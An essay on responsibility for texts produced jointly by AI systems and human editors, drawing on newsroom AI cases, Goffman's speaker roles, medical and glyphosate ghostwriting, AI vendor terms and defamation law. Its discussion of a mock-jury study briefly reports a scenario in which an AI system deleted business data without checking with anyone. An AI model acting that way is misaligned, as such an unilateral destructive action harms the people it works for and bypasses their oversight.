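# Responsibility for work produced jointly by AI systems and human editors

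## Who does what in a text made by people and AI

When people produce a text together, there are established ways to decide who answers for it. Voters hold politicians to speeches that others wrote, and someone libelled by a newspaper can sue both the newspaper and the reporter. These arrangements developed when every contributor was human. Now one contributor is often a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it, and it is less clear who must explain an error, who deserves blame for it, who pays, and who takes the credit when the text is good.

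Texts that combine human and AI writing are common. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs, where some of the team work. The detector flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-generated, and 43% of the flagged articles combined human and machine passages. The detector could not show who had done what in these mixed articles. The team also checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI to readers.

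### The pipeline and its variants

A human–AI pipeline is the sequence of steps (prompting, drafting, editing, approving, publishing) that produces a text made by people and AI. An AI system carries out some of the steps, and people carry out the rest. "Editor" here means anyone who reviews, changes or approves the text before publication, whatever their job title. The publisher makes the text public, and the vendor makes or supplies the AI system.

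At Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's Plain Dealer newspaper, AI drafts articles and people edit them. *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026) describes the process. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to a "rewrite" editor. The editor prompts a chatbot to turn them into an article, reviews the draft and sends it back to the reporter for a final review. The newspaper expects reporters in its outlying counties to file four stories a day this way. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), both the editor and the reporter verify the result, including the quotations, which the tool is most likely to get wrong. Most of these stories carry only the reporter's byline. The reporter shares it with an "Express Desk" only after doing very little, such as forwarding a press release.

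Officially, two people check everything. One staff member told Oremus and Nover that the guardrails were minimal, which the paper's editor, Chris Quinn, disputed. In September 2026 the site ran a story under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, that the site called the byline an error and reassigned the story to its Express Desk, which uses AI tools. Readers of the original page could not have known that the reporter had not checked the story.

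When a person drafts and AI edits, the AI can add material or change the meaning without the person noticing, even though the ideas and most of the words start out human. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, ran his draft of a book review through an AI tool, which added material from a Guardian review of the same book. Preston missed it and the New York Times printed it. Subtler changes are probably more common. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, and found that the models shifted the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. That sentence is grammatical, so a student checking only the grammar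 would miss the reversal. The models were small and cheap, and better ones may do less damage.

Finally, some AI output is published without anyone reading it first. Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, admitted in 2025 that it was testing fully AI-generated articles, which it published without editorial review under the names of journalists who did not exist. More often, the lack of review is unplanned. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list in which more than half of the books were fake (Fortune, 2025). A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI and not double-checked its output. King Features distributed the section containing the list, and the Sun-Times published it without a review by its own editorial team. The freelancer, the syndicator and the newspaper could each assume that another had checked the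 list.

### A story about a contractor

In a hypothetical case, a local newspaper has an AI system draft a news story from court records. The draft reports a fraud suit against a named contractor, but the system made up the suit. An editor improves the prose and approves the story, which runs under a reporter's byline.

The editor improved the wording of the sentences, including the false one. Catching the error would have meant going back to the court records, which is a different and much slower job than improving prose.

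Two parties wrote the contractor story and a third has signed it, so "Who wrote this?" is not a very useful question. The sociologist Erving Goffman had the same difficulty with the word "speaker", and in *Forms of Talk* (1981) he divided it into three roles. The animator is the "sounding box", the body the words physically come out of. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". When a politician reads out a speechwriter's text, the politician is animator and principal and the speechwriter is the author. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, points out that when a spokesperson delivers the text, a different party holds each role. The press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the head of state is the principal. Goffman adds that a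 principal is a person acting in some capacity, and often speaks for a larger body. For example, a radio announcer's words commit the station and perhaps the sponsor.

So composing a text and being bound by it were separate roles well before machines could compose. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, build on this distinction by letting several parties share each role, which Goffman had only hinted at. They also rename Goffman's "author" the "designer", because in ordinary English "author" covers both the person who words a text and the person who stands behind it. In their model of a scholarly article, the human and the AI share the designer role, and the AI can take a large part of it. The animator role is spread along a chain from the person typing, through the AI interface and the internet provider, to the publisher. The principal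 remains human. Whether an AI could ever count as an author in the fuller sense is a separate dispute. Following their own advice, they state in a closing note that they used the DeepSeek model, reviewed and edited the content, and take full responsibility for it.

O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that publishers do more than pass on a text. In 2025, the BBC recorded a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman and, on legal advice, cut a line about an American president before the broadcast. They consider Bregman the only principal in the hall, but they count the BBC as a principal in the broadcast too, because it decided what the audience would hear. They don't make publishers full principals, because they fear that publishers would then refuse anything risky. They suggest that the human author should answer for truth and originality, and the publisher for the soundness of its procedures.

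The contractor story fits this scheme only partly. The AI and the editor both shaped the wording, the byline presents the reporter as principal, and the newspaper is an additional principal. The fraud suit is harder to place. O'Driscoll and McGreal's designer decides how to say something that the principal already has to say, but no human in the newsroom had a fraud suit to report. That claim came in with the wording. Goffman's older definition, in which the author picks the sentiments as well as the words, describes the AI's part better. O'Driscoll and McGreal can reply that a person becomes the principal by deciding which AI-generated content to keep and stand behind. That seems right for an editor who has read a claim and understood where it came from, but not for a reporter on her honeymoon. Goffman's scheme identifies the party whom readers will hold responsible for the text, but it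 doesn't settle whether that party deserves it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. Four of them matter here.

Answerability is being the right party to ask for reasons, explanation and correction. The philosopher Graham Hubbs puts the core of it plainly: to answer for an action is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it. For a published work, *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) lists what this involves in practice, namely defending the work, responding to challenges, and revising or retracting it. Blameworthiness is deserving moral criticism for something one did or failed to do. Liability is a legal duty to pay, correct or be punished, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Credit is recognition, ownership or reward. (Moral philosophers cut the subject up in other ways. David Shoemaker's *Attributability,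 Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), for instance, separates the three notions in its title.)

The duty to explain a text, the blame for its errors, the legal liability and the credit can each fall to a different party. In one version of the contractor story, the managing editor knows that the drafting tool sometimes invents cases, but falsely tells the editor that a colleague has checked every case in the draft against the court's own index. The editor has no reason to doubt this and approves the story. When the contractor calls, the editor is the right person to ask, having approved the text, and can give an honest and good explanation that shifts the blame to the managing editor. If the contractor sues and wins, the company that owns the newspaper pays. Until the morning of the call, the reporter, whose name is on the story, had been getting the credit.

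The editor in this version is answerable but not blameworthy. Asking someone for an answer comes before judging them, but people tend to hear "you must answer for this" as an accusation, so the distinction is easy to overlook. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, which distinguishes answerability from liability, adds that whoever holds someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer.

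Responsibility for the real reading list was harder to divide. Buscaglia took the blame for what he called "a really stupid error on my part", and King Features fired him. The Sun-Times had to explain itself to its readers and rewrote its policies. Buscaglia, a freelancer, probably did not deserve all of the blame, because the newspaper had printed the section without reading it. In *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (UW–Madison School of Journalism and Mass Communication, 2026), journalism professor Tomás Dodds calls blaming the journalist for an AI error "the easy solution" when the organisation has offered no guidelines or training.

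Credit and blame for work made with AI may be assigned differently. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes authorship as a status that carries both, and reports an influential argument that AI separates them. *What Makes Creation Human?* gives a version of this argument in which people who use AI bear full responsibility for what goes wrong, while the public credits the system with some of what goes right.

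### What older rules assume about the other contributor

The older rules for shared work differ a good deal, but they were all made with a human collaborator in mind. They take it for granted that the other contributor

1. can explain and vouch for what they wrote;
2. can be sued, dismissed or disgraced;
3. makes errors that look like errors;
4. writes no faster than an editor can read.

A rule that depends on any of these may no longer hold when the contributor is a machine, but other rules should apply unchanged.

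In early 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations in a story by its reporter Benj Edwards, who could later explain how it had happened. An experimental tool had refused to process a source's blog post, so Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and paraphrases from that exchange ended up in his notes as quotations. An AI system can also produce an explanation on request, and a good one can point to the source behind each sentence, such as a court filing. But that explanation is more generated text, which somebody has to check, and nobody has vouched for it. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nobody Did This* that even a person who prompted, reviewed and accepted a passage may be unable to defend it when challenged, and that no log of the process will show whether they can. The paper is a workshop proposal and reports no experiment of its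 own, but it cites research in which workers often misremembered which parts of a mixed text had come from the AI.

Ars Technica fired Edwards, and the New York Times dropped Preston. A newspaper can also stop using an AI tool, but the tool loses no job or reputation, so the threat of being sued, dismissed or disgraced cannot have made it careful beforehand. The vendor has money and a reputation to lose, but it never saw the story. People sometimes blame the machine. In the mock-jury experiment *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a quarter of the usable responses (97 of 389) assigned some fault to the AI system, and one participant gave it 65% for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first". In the second phase, that blame shifted towards the victim or the person using the AI, and proportional rescaling of the shares did not explain the whole shift. Blame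 placed on a machine seems to move to people, so the contractor would have reason to worry about who receives it.

The assumption about errors was never quite true of humans, since a competent liar writes smoothly. Still, editors could usually treat a muddled paragraph as a sign of muddled reporting and check it more closely. AI systems break that link. Russell and colleagues define hallucinations as output that is fluent and coherent but false. They fact-checked articles from 2025, 100 that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one hallucination in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long chains of document edits, and even the best models available that spring had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content by the end. The errors were sparse but severe,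 with no visible sign that anything had gone wrong. Stronger models have come out since then and presumably make fewer errors, but rare errors in clean prose are the hardest kind for an editor to stay alert for.

Of the assumptions, the one about speed depends most on how the publisher sets up the pipeline. An editor with four short stories a day, as in Cleveland, has time to check each one. At the business site Quartz, Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026, and put the usual output at around 20,000 words a day. One person can read 20,000 words in an hour and a half but does not have time to check them, since 52 articles in an eight-hour day allow about nine minutes each for finding the story, prompting, reading and everything else. Looking up one lawsuit in a county court's records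 could take all nine minutes.

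## Answering for words a ghostwriter wrote

Ghostwriting has a settled rule that a text counts as the named person's own statement once that person authorises it, even though someone else wrote it. If a president reads out a promise that a speechwriter thought of, the president has made that promise and the president, not the speechwriter, is expected to keep it.

### How a text becomes the signer's own

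The rule makes sense if asserting something mainly means taking on a commitment. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares versions of this idea. In the version associated with C. S. Peirce, a person who asserts a claim accepts liability if it turns out to be false. In Robert Brandom's, the person accepts a duty to defend the claim when someone challenges it, which is close to answerability. Shapiro finds Brandom's version more defensible. In either version, a person can take on the commitment for a sentence that somebody else wrote.

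A person can take on responsibility for a sentence without uttering it. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* discusses cases in which a principal asserts something through a proxy who speaks for them. In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, issued a denial, and a reporter wrote that Obama had asserted it "through his spokesperson". In Ludwig's analysis, other people recognise the spokesperson's role, and words spoken in that role signal that the principal is committed, much as if the principal had spoken. Institutions often act through proxies too. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, as Ludwig (2017) notes in *Proxy Agency*, the corporation files for bankruptcy.

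The public can see that a spokesperson speaks for someone else, but a ghostwriter's words appear under the principal's name alone. Both arrangements depend on the principal's authorisation, which has limits. Larry Speakes, Ronald Reagan's spokesman, had authority to speak for the president but not to make up quotations. At the 1985 Geneva summit he gave reporters remarks that Reagan had never made, as he admitted in a memoir three years later. Until then the public believed the remarks were Reagan's, just as Cleveland.com readers believed a story was the work of a reporter who was on her honeymoon. Neither Reagan nor the reporter had adopted the words, and both were entitled to disown them. A reporter who had agreed to let the desk use her byline on anything it produced would have a weaker case for disowning a story.

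Someone who adopts a text is committed to what it says even if they have not read it. People who sign contracts unread are generally bound by them, and a politician who first sees a speech on the autocue has still given it. The basketball player Charles Barkley complained of being misquoted in his own autobiography, and people still retell the complaint as a joke. The rule makes sense because otherwise the most careless signers would escape responsibility most easily. But a signer who has not read the text cannot defend it, even though they are the right person to ask about it. Their signature may also mislead readers who take it to mean that the signer did the work.

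Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea of proxy speech to machines well before chatbots were common. Nickel argues that language-generating systems can author original messages and simulate much of what a speaker does with words. Who is responsible for the result is an open question, and Nickel would have law or convention assign responsibility to some party other than the machine. Ghostwriting suggests that this can work, because people have always been able to adopt a text as their own regardless of what its drafter was thinking. Assigning responsibility is easier when an editor approves a particular text than when a chatbot talks to customers unsupervised, because someone has to accept responsibility for the chatbot's sentences before they exist.

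### Why speeches pass and medical papers do not

Most people think it is worse for a professor to sign a drug company's article than for a president to read a speechwriter's speech, even though both adopt someone else's words. The usual complaint is deception. Speeches have a good defense, since everyone knows about speechwriters. Memoirs are a slightly less clear case, because some readers surely believe the celebrity wrote the book, but the story is still the celebrity's own. Readers of a medical journal don't assume that someone else wrote the article. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, calls academic authorship "an assertion of intellectual responsibility" and says that readers expect a review article to contain the analysis and conclusions of the people who signed it.

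Student work shows that the problem with ghostwriting goes beyond deception about who wrote the text. A teacher who assigns an essay on Hamlet wants evidence of what the student can do. A student who buys an essay, agrees with every word and can defend it under questioning has adopted it as fully as any president adopts a speech, but has still cheated. A signature can both commit the signer to the text and certify something about the signer, and adopting the text achieves only the first.

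Medical papers combine evidence with expert judgement, and readers rely on both. Doctors cannot rerun a drug trial, so they trust that an independent expert has weighed the evidence. Defenders of ghostwritten papers often reply that a true article harms nobody, whoever drafted it. That argument is fair for a table of results but much less convincing for a review, whose main contribution is a judgement about which studies deserve weight. A reader who knew that the manufacturer had made that judgement would read the review differently.

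The wording matters surprisingly little. Stern and Lemmens (2011) harshly criticize ghostwriting in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, but they worry less about a research group that hires a professional writer while keeping control of its data and analysis. In that case, they would only have the article report what the writer did. A news byline seems closer to the medical paper than to the speech, since readers take it to mean that the reporter found out the facts.

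### Wyeth's drafts and the doctors who signed them

The best-documented case of medical ghostwriting concerns Prempro, a hormone therapy for menopause made by the drug company Wyeth. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer, and the litigation opened up some 1,500 internal documents. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to reconstruct how the articles came about. (Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but took no money for the article.)

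Wyeth hired a company called DesignWrite, which wrote a first draft and revised it to include Wyeth's comments. The doctor who would sign as author first saw the paper in this second draft. DesignWrite worked any comments from the doctor into a third draft, helped submit the paper to a journal, and drafted replies to the journal's reviewers. It charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and, at first, $20,000 for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the doctors were paid for signing, but they did get a publication.

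Wyeth had usually decided what a paper would say before it chose the author. In 2000 a planning meeting suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions were to discuss why progestins "may not be responsible". Eden's article appeared in 2003 and found no physiological basis for blaming progestins. By then a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, had shown that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer. Wyeth also considered reusing old papers with new authors. When someone asked how to do this, a Wyeth employee, Gerald Burr, advised giving the new authors the ghostwriter's draft without the previous author's changes, because Wyeth owned that version.

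Some of the doctors did more than sign their names. Sandra Leiblum, invited to co-author an article on menopause and sexuality, asked whether this would make her "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer. DesignWrite's Karen Mittleman had already promised her "complete editorial control" and explained the appeal by saying "we become your postdocs!" Leiblum found many factual errors in the outline and thought it gave too much weight to hormones and too little to relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her many changes. Another author tried to have the ghostwriter credited but failed.

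Leiblum edited the draft well and had the expertise to do so. Even so, Fugh-Berman lists the 2004 article by Bachmann and Leiblum among those that carried Wyeth's messages, because one passage linked the loss of oestrogen to lower self-esteem and diminished desire. DesignWrite generally allowed revisions that left the marketing message intact. An expert who corrects a finished draft can remove its errors, but somebody else has already chosen the subject, the evidence and the emphasis. The same would be true of a draft from an AI system, even if no marketing department were involved.

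### Should a guest author face a fraud claim?

A "guest author" signs a paper without having done enough to count as its author. Stern and Lemmens found no public sanction against any of the established academics linked to ghostwritten papers. Universities were cautious about damaging careers, and journals earned money from reprints. Since nobody else was acting, Stern and Lemmens proposed that readers sue.

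Civil fraud requires a knowingly false statement, made to obtain something of value, that causes harm. Many medical journals make authors sign a form confirming that they contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the article, and approved the final version. A guest author who only reads and approves the article has met only one of the three conditions, so the signed form is false. In return, the guest gets a publication, which helps with promotions, grants and work as an expert witness. This harms subscribers, who paid for articles that were supposed to meet the journal's rules. If a subscription costs $100 and buys 100 articles, each fraudulent article costs each subscriber a dollar.

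A subscriber who lost a dollar has little reason to sue, so Stern and Lemmens turn to RICO, the American racketeering statute. RICO applies to people who commit at least two related fraudulent acts within ten years, which could cover a guest author who signs two papers for the same product, and it allows triple damages. The readers of a journal with 10,000 subscribers could then claim $30,000 as a class. That sum is trivial for a drug company, but Stern and Lemmens are targeting the professor, who might be deterred by the prospect of a public fraud suit.

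The reader's financial loss is the weakest step in the theory, because a subscriber who never opened the article has lost very little, and a court might well find that they lost nothing. Fraud also requires knowledge, so the theory covers a guest author who knew the form was false but not someone like Leiblum, who revised heavily and could honestly believe that she qualified. In *Strom v. Scios*, the closest modern case that Stern and Lemmens cite, the court let the US government proceed with a claim involving ghostwritten articles, but the alleged fraud seems to have concerned what the articles said about the drug rather than who had signed them. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) identifies a more serious injury, to the patient whose doctor relied on an article with false safety data.

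Stern and Lemmens do have one precedent. In 1926 the Hartford-Empire company was struggling to patent a method of moulding glass. Its employees wrote an article praising the method as an important advance and got William Clarke, the president of a glass workers' union, to sign it. Hartford cited the article to the Patent Office and obtained the patent. It then sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas, and won on appeal, with the appeals court quoting the article. Hazel-Atlas had suspected that Clarke didn't write the article, but he would not admit it when interviewed. In 1944 the Supreme Court threw out the judgment and the patent. Hartford protested that the article's claims were true, and the Court answered, "Truth needs no disguise." The Patent Office barred the lawyers who had used the article. Stern and Lemmens mention no penalty for Clarke.

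### The glyphosate review

A more recent dispute concerns glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of them Monsanto employees, published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluding that Roundup poses no health risk to humans. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions". In 2017, litigation over whether Roundup causes cancer made the company's emails public. In one, a Monsanto scientist proposed that the company write another paper and that outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled handling the 2000 review that way. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a May 2000 email thanking seven employees for three years of work, including "writing".

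The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, quotes co-editor-in-chief Martin van den Berg's reasons. He said that Monsanto employees "may have contributed to the writing" without credit as co-authors, and that the named authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto. He also objected that the conclusions about cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed. He did not claim to have proved fraud or settled whether glyphosate causes cancer.

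The journal withdrew the paper without getting an explanation from anyone who had signed it. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, and Williams did not reply to van den Berg. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of a breach of its ghostwriting policy. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the acknowledgements properly described the company's role. Juries have awarded billions of dollars against Monsanto in trials where lawyers used the emails, but the plaintiffs were suing over cancer rather than authorship.

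Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call the retraction censorship because van den Berg showed no scientific error. They say that competitors owned the missing studies, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that later reviews with full access reached similar conclusions. These arguments concern whether the paper was right, not whose judgement it contained. Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto, defends the authors on the question of judgement in an Undark interview, *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He would expect company staff to have supplied written summaries of the studies, and considers it "a tremendous stretch" to say that the three authors did not own the interpretations. Asked whether they might only have signed the paper,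 he conceded that the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors, even by the standards of the time. The emails make it hard to doubt that employees did a good deal of the writing, but they don't establish how much independent thinking Williams, Kroes and Munro put in.

Borgert and colleagues disclose that they used AI to assemble their own summaries into "an initial rough draft" of the editorial. This is acceptable by the standards they apply to the 2000 review, and it would probably satisfy Stern and Lemmens too, since the human authors supplied the points and declared the help.

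Authorship can remain in dispute even after a signed declaration. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating two more glyphosate papers. David Kirkland, who co-authored one from 2013, denies that it was ghostwritten and points out that its text assigns "sole responsibility for the writing and content" to its two authors. Yet a memo described in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) indicates that the US Environmental Protection Agency has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential 2013 paper, apparently the same one.

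### What ghostwriters promise and vendors do not

A named author and a ghostwriter can divide the risk between themselves by contract. Terms vary, but in a typical memoir agreement each side gives warranties, which are promises that certain things are true. The ghostwriter warrants that the writing is original and infringes nobody's copyright, and the named author warrants the facts he or she supplied. Each side also gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses if its own warranty is false. The named author approves the final text, usually owns it, and often gets a promise of secrecy from the ghostwriter.

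Suppose a celebrity's ghostwritten memoir falsely accuses a former business partner of theft. If the celebrity told the story in an interview, the celebrity bears the loss. If the ghostwriter added it from careless research, and had warranted that research, the celebrity can recover the loss from the ghostwriter, but only as far as the ghostwriter can pay. The partner is not a party to their agreement and can sue the celebrity in either case.

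AI vendors' terms resemble parts of this arrangement. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave customers whatever rights the companies had in the output. Both also told customers to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate, which parallels a client's approval of a ghostwritten text. Both offered business customers an indemnity against claims that the output infringed someone's intellectual property. The indemnity excluded, among other things, claims arising from the customer's own modifications, so an editor who rewrites a draft, as the job may require, can weaken the protection.

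Both companies supplied output "as is", with no warranty that it was true, and their indemnities for infringement did not cover defamation. A newspaper sued by the contractor over an invented fraud suit could not use such terms to pass the loss back to the vendor. OpenAI's terms of use also forbade customers to present output as human-written, whereas a ghostwriter is often paid to let the client claim the work as their own.

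### When the ghostwriter is a machine

Adoption applies to AI drafts without much difficulty, because it depends on what the named person does. The older rules also make assumptions about the other contributor, which matter later, when the named person needs help answering for the text.

A human ghostwriter can usually say where a claim came from, and may have the interview on tape. Logdberg (2011), in *Being the Ghost in the Machine*, describes almost 11 years as a medical writer, mostly without seeing the finished papers or caring to, but someone could still have called Logdberg with questions. Clients can also sue a ghostwriter or stop hiring one, although secrecy protects ghostwriters from public disgrace, which removes some of the reason to be careful.

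Professional ghostwriters had already weakened the assumption that bad work looks bad. DesignWrite's copy was good enough for medical journals, and it took a specialist like Leiblum to see what was wrong with the outline she received. But DesignWrite worked slowly, producing just over 50 peer-reviewed publications for Wyeth's hormone products between 1997 and 2003. Quartz ran about as many articles under one byline in a single day. Journal papers are far longer and harder to write than business briefs, but a doctor who received one draft every few months had time to read it, and those who signed without reading did so by choice.

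The largest difference between a ghostwriter and a chatbot is in the warranty. A memoirist whose ghostwriter invented a theft can demand an explanation and then compensation. If an editor asks a chatbot to guarantee every fact in the contractor story, it may well produce the guarantee, but it has no money to pay a claim, and the vendor has already declined to guarantee those facts.

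## How defamation law treats each participant in a publication

The contractor never signed anything with the newspaper or the vendor, so they can't rely on the promises in those companies' contracts and would have to sue for defamation. American courts generally follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of court-made law. Under § 558, a claimant must show a false and defamatory statement about them, its publication to at least one other person without a legal privilege, fault amounting at least to negligence, and harm, which courts presume for some kinds of statement. A statement is defamatory if it tends to damage someone's reputation.

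Most of this would be easy for the contractor to prove. The fraud suit doesn't exist, and an accusation of fraud is among the most damaging things a newspaper can print about a business. Newspapers have a privilege to report accusations from court records if the report is fair and accurate, but the privilege can't cover a lawsuit that isn't in the records. The harder questions are whom to sue and whether they were at fault.

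### Repeating a libel

Under § 578 of the Restatement, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it". A newspaper that prints a rival's false claim that the mayor takes bribes has defamed the mayor, even if it names the rival and quotes the claim accurately. Otherwise anyone could avoid liability for spreading a libel by attributing it to someone else. But under § 581, those who only deliver or transmit the statement, such as newsagents, are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory.

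Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* observes that the elements of defamation presume an identifiable human speaker, which makes it hard to say who is speaking when a chatbot invents something. The contractor can avoid that problem by suing the newspaper. If the AI draft counts as a statement, the newspaper repeated it, and if it doesn't, the newspaper made the statement first. The liability is the same. The editor who approved the story is in the same position, and the contractor can sue both, although a court would judge each one's fault separately. (Some countries' press laws pick out one named person instead.)

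In English law, section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to people who only helped produce or distribute a statement, such as printers, booksellers and internet hosts, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel. The statement's author, editor and publisher cannot use this defence. The Act defines an author as the statement's originator, an editor as anyone with "editorial or equivalent responsibility" for the content or the decision to publish it, and a publisher as a business that issues material to the public. Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 further protects everyone else by allowing a court to hear a claim against them only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or publisher.

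In the contractor story, the newspaper is plainly a publisher and the person who approved the draft an editor. The author is harder to identify, because no person originated the claim about the fraud suit. The vendor might argue that it only ran a service that made text available, but the exemption for such services fits a company that stores or retrieves other people's statements much better than one whose system composes new ones. The media law blog Inforrm calls the question of who publishes an AI-generated statement one of the most difficult in this area. The question hardly matters for a newspaper story, since the Act leaves the contractor two defendants even if nobody is the author. The reporter who was on her honeymoon would have a good chance of avoiding liability, because she neither originated the story nor decided to run it.

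An author, editor or publisher in England can also be liable for a libel that nobody intended. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026) retells the case of a satirical piece in the Sunday Chronicle about an Englishman called Artemus Jones, who was supposedly having an affair with a French woman at a festival in Dieppe. The publishers said they had made up the name and the story, but a London barrister was called Artemus Jones, and his wife read the paper. Jones sued and won, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1909. Claimants must now prove serious harm. A publisher also has a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, though that belief would be hard to defend if nobody had looked up the lawsuit.

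### What counts as fault in America

American publishers faced similarly strict liability until *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Times had run an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement that got several facts wrong. It said, for example, that police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

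The Times could have caught the errors by checking the advertisement against its own news files, and the Court considered its failure to do so negligent at most. The Court did not accept that the Times "knew" what was in the files, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. The contractor's newspaper had the court records, and had even given them to the AI system, but by the same reasoning it did not know what they contained.

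*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explained recklessness. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for the Senate, read out on television a union member's false accusation that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union boss, without checking it. The Court held that failing to check was not reckless in itself, because a defendant is reckless only if he "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". But a defendant cannot win just by swearing that he had no doubts. A jury may disbelieve him if he made up the story, if it rested wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, or if he had obvious reasons to doubt his informant.

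In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper reported a witness's claim that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had promised her and her sister jobs and a holiday for helping to discredit the incumbent's office. The paper never interviewed the sister, who was the obvious person to ask, and never listened to tapes of a relevant interview that it had requested and received from Connaughton. The Supreme Court repeated that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but it held that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category" and upheld the jury's $200,000 award.

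In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson said that the journalist Janet Malcolm had attributed to him things he never said, including a description of himself as an "intellectual gigolo". Because journalists routinely edit quotations, the Supreme Court held that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The magazine's fault and the writer's were separate questions throughout the case. At trial, a jury cleared the magazine but could not agree on damages against Malcolm, and a second jury later cleared her too.

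An AI system that "cleans up" a quotation can easily change its meaning, as models did to a student's opinion of self-driving cars in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. Malcolm knew what she had typed, but a reporter may not notice the system's change. In that case nobody has knowingly falsified anything, and a politician misquoted this way would probably lose a defamation suit.

The contractor has an easier case. The Court extended the actual malice rule to public figures in 1967, but in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) it let states set a lower fault standard for private people, as long as they required some fault. Most states chose negligence, so a private contractor needs to show only that the newspaper checked less than a reasonably careful newspaper would have.

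### Four analogies for an AI draft

How much checking is reasonable depends on what an AI draft resembles. The most favorable comparison for a publisher is with a report from a wire service, an agency that supplies ready-made stories to many newspapers. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court excused a newspaper that had reprinted a false agency dispatch. It reasoned that no paper could verify every item from an established agency and still publish promptly. Courts in many other states adopted the same defense, usually on four conditions: the agency is reputable, the paper does not know the story is false, nothing in the story should have alerted the paper that it was false, and the paper prints it without substantial changes.

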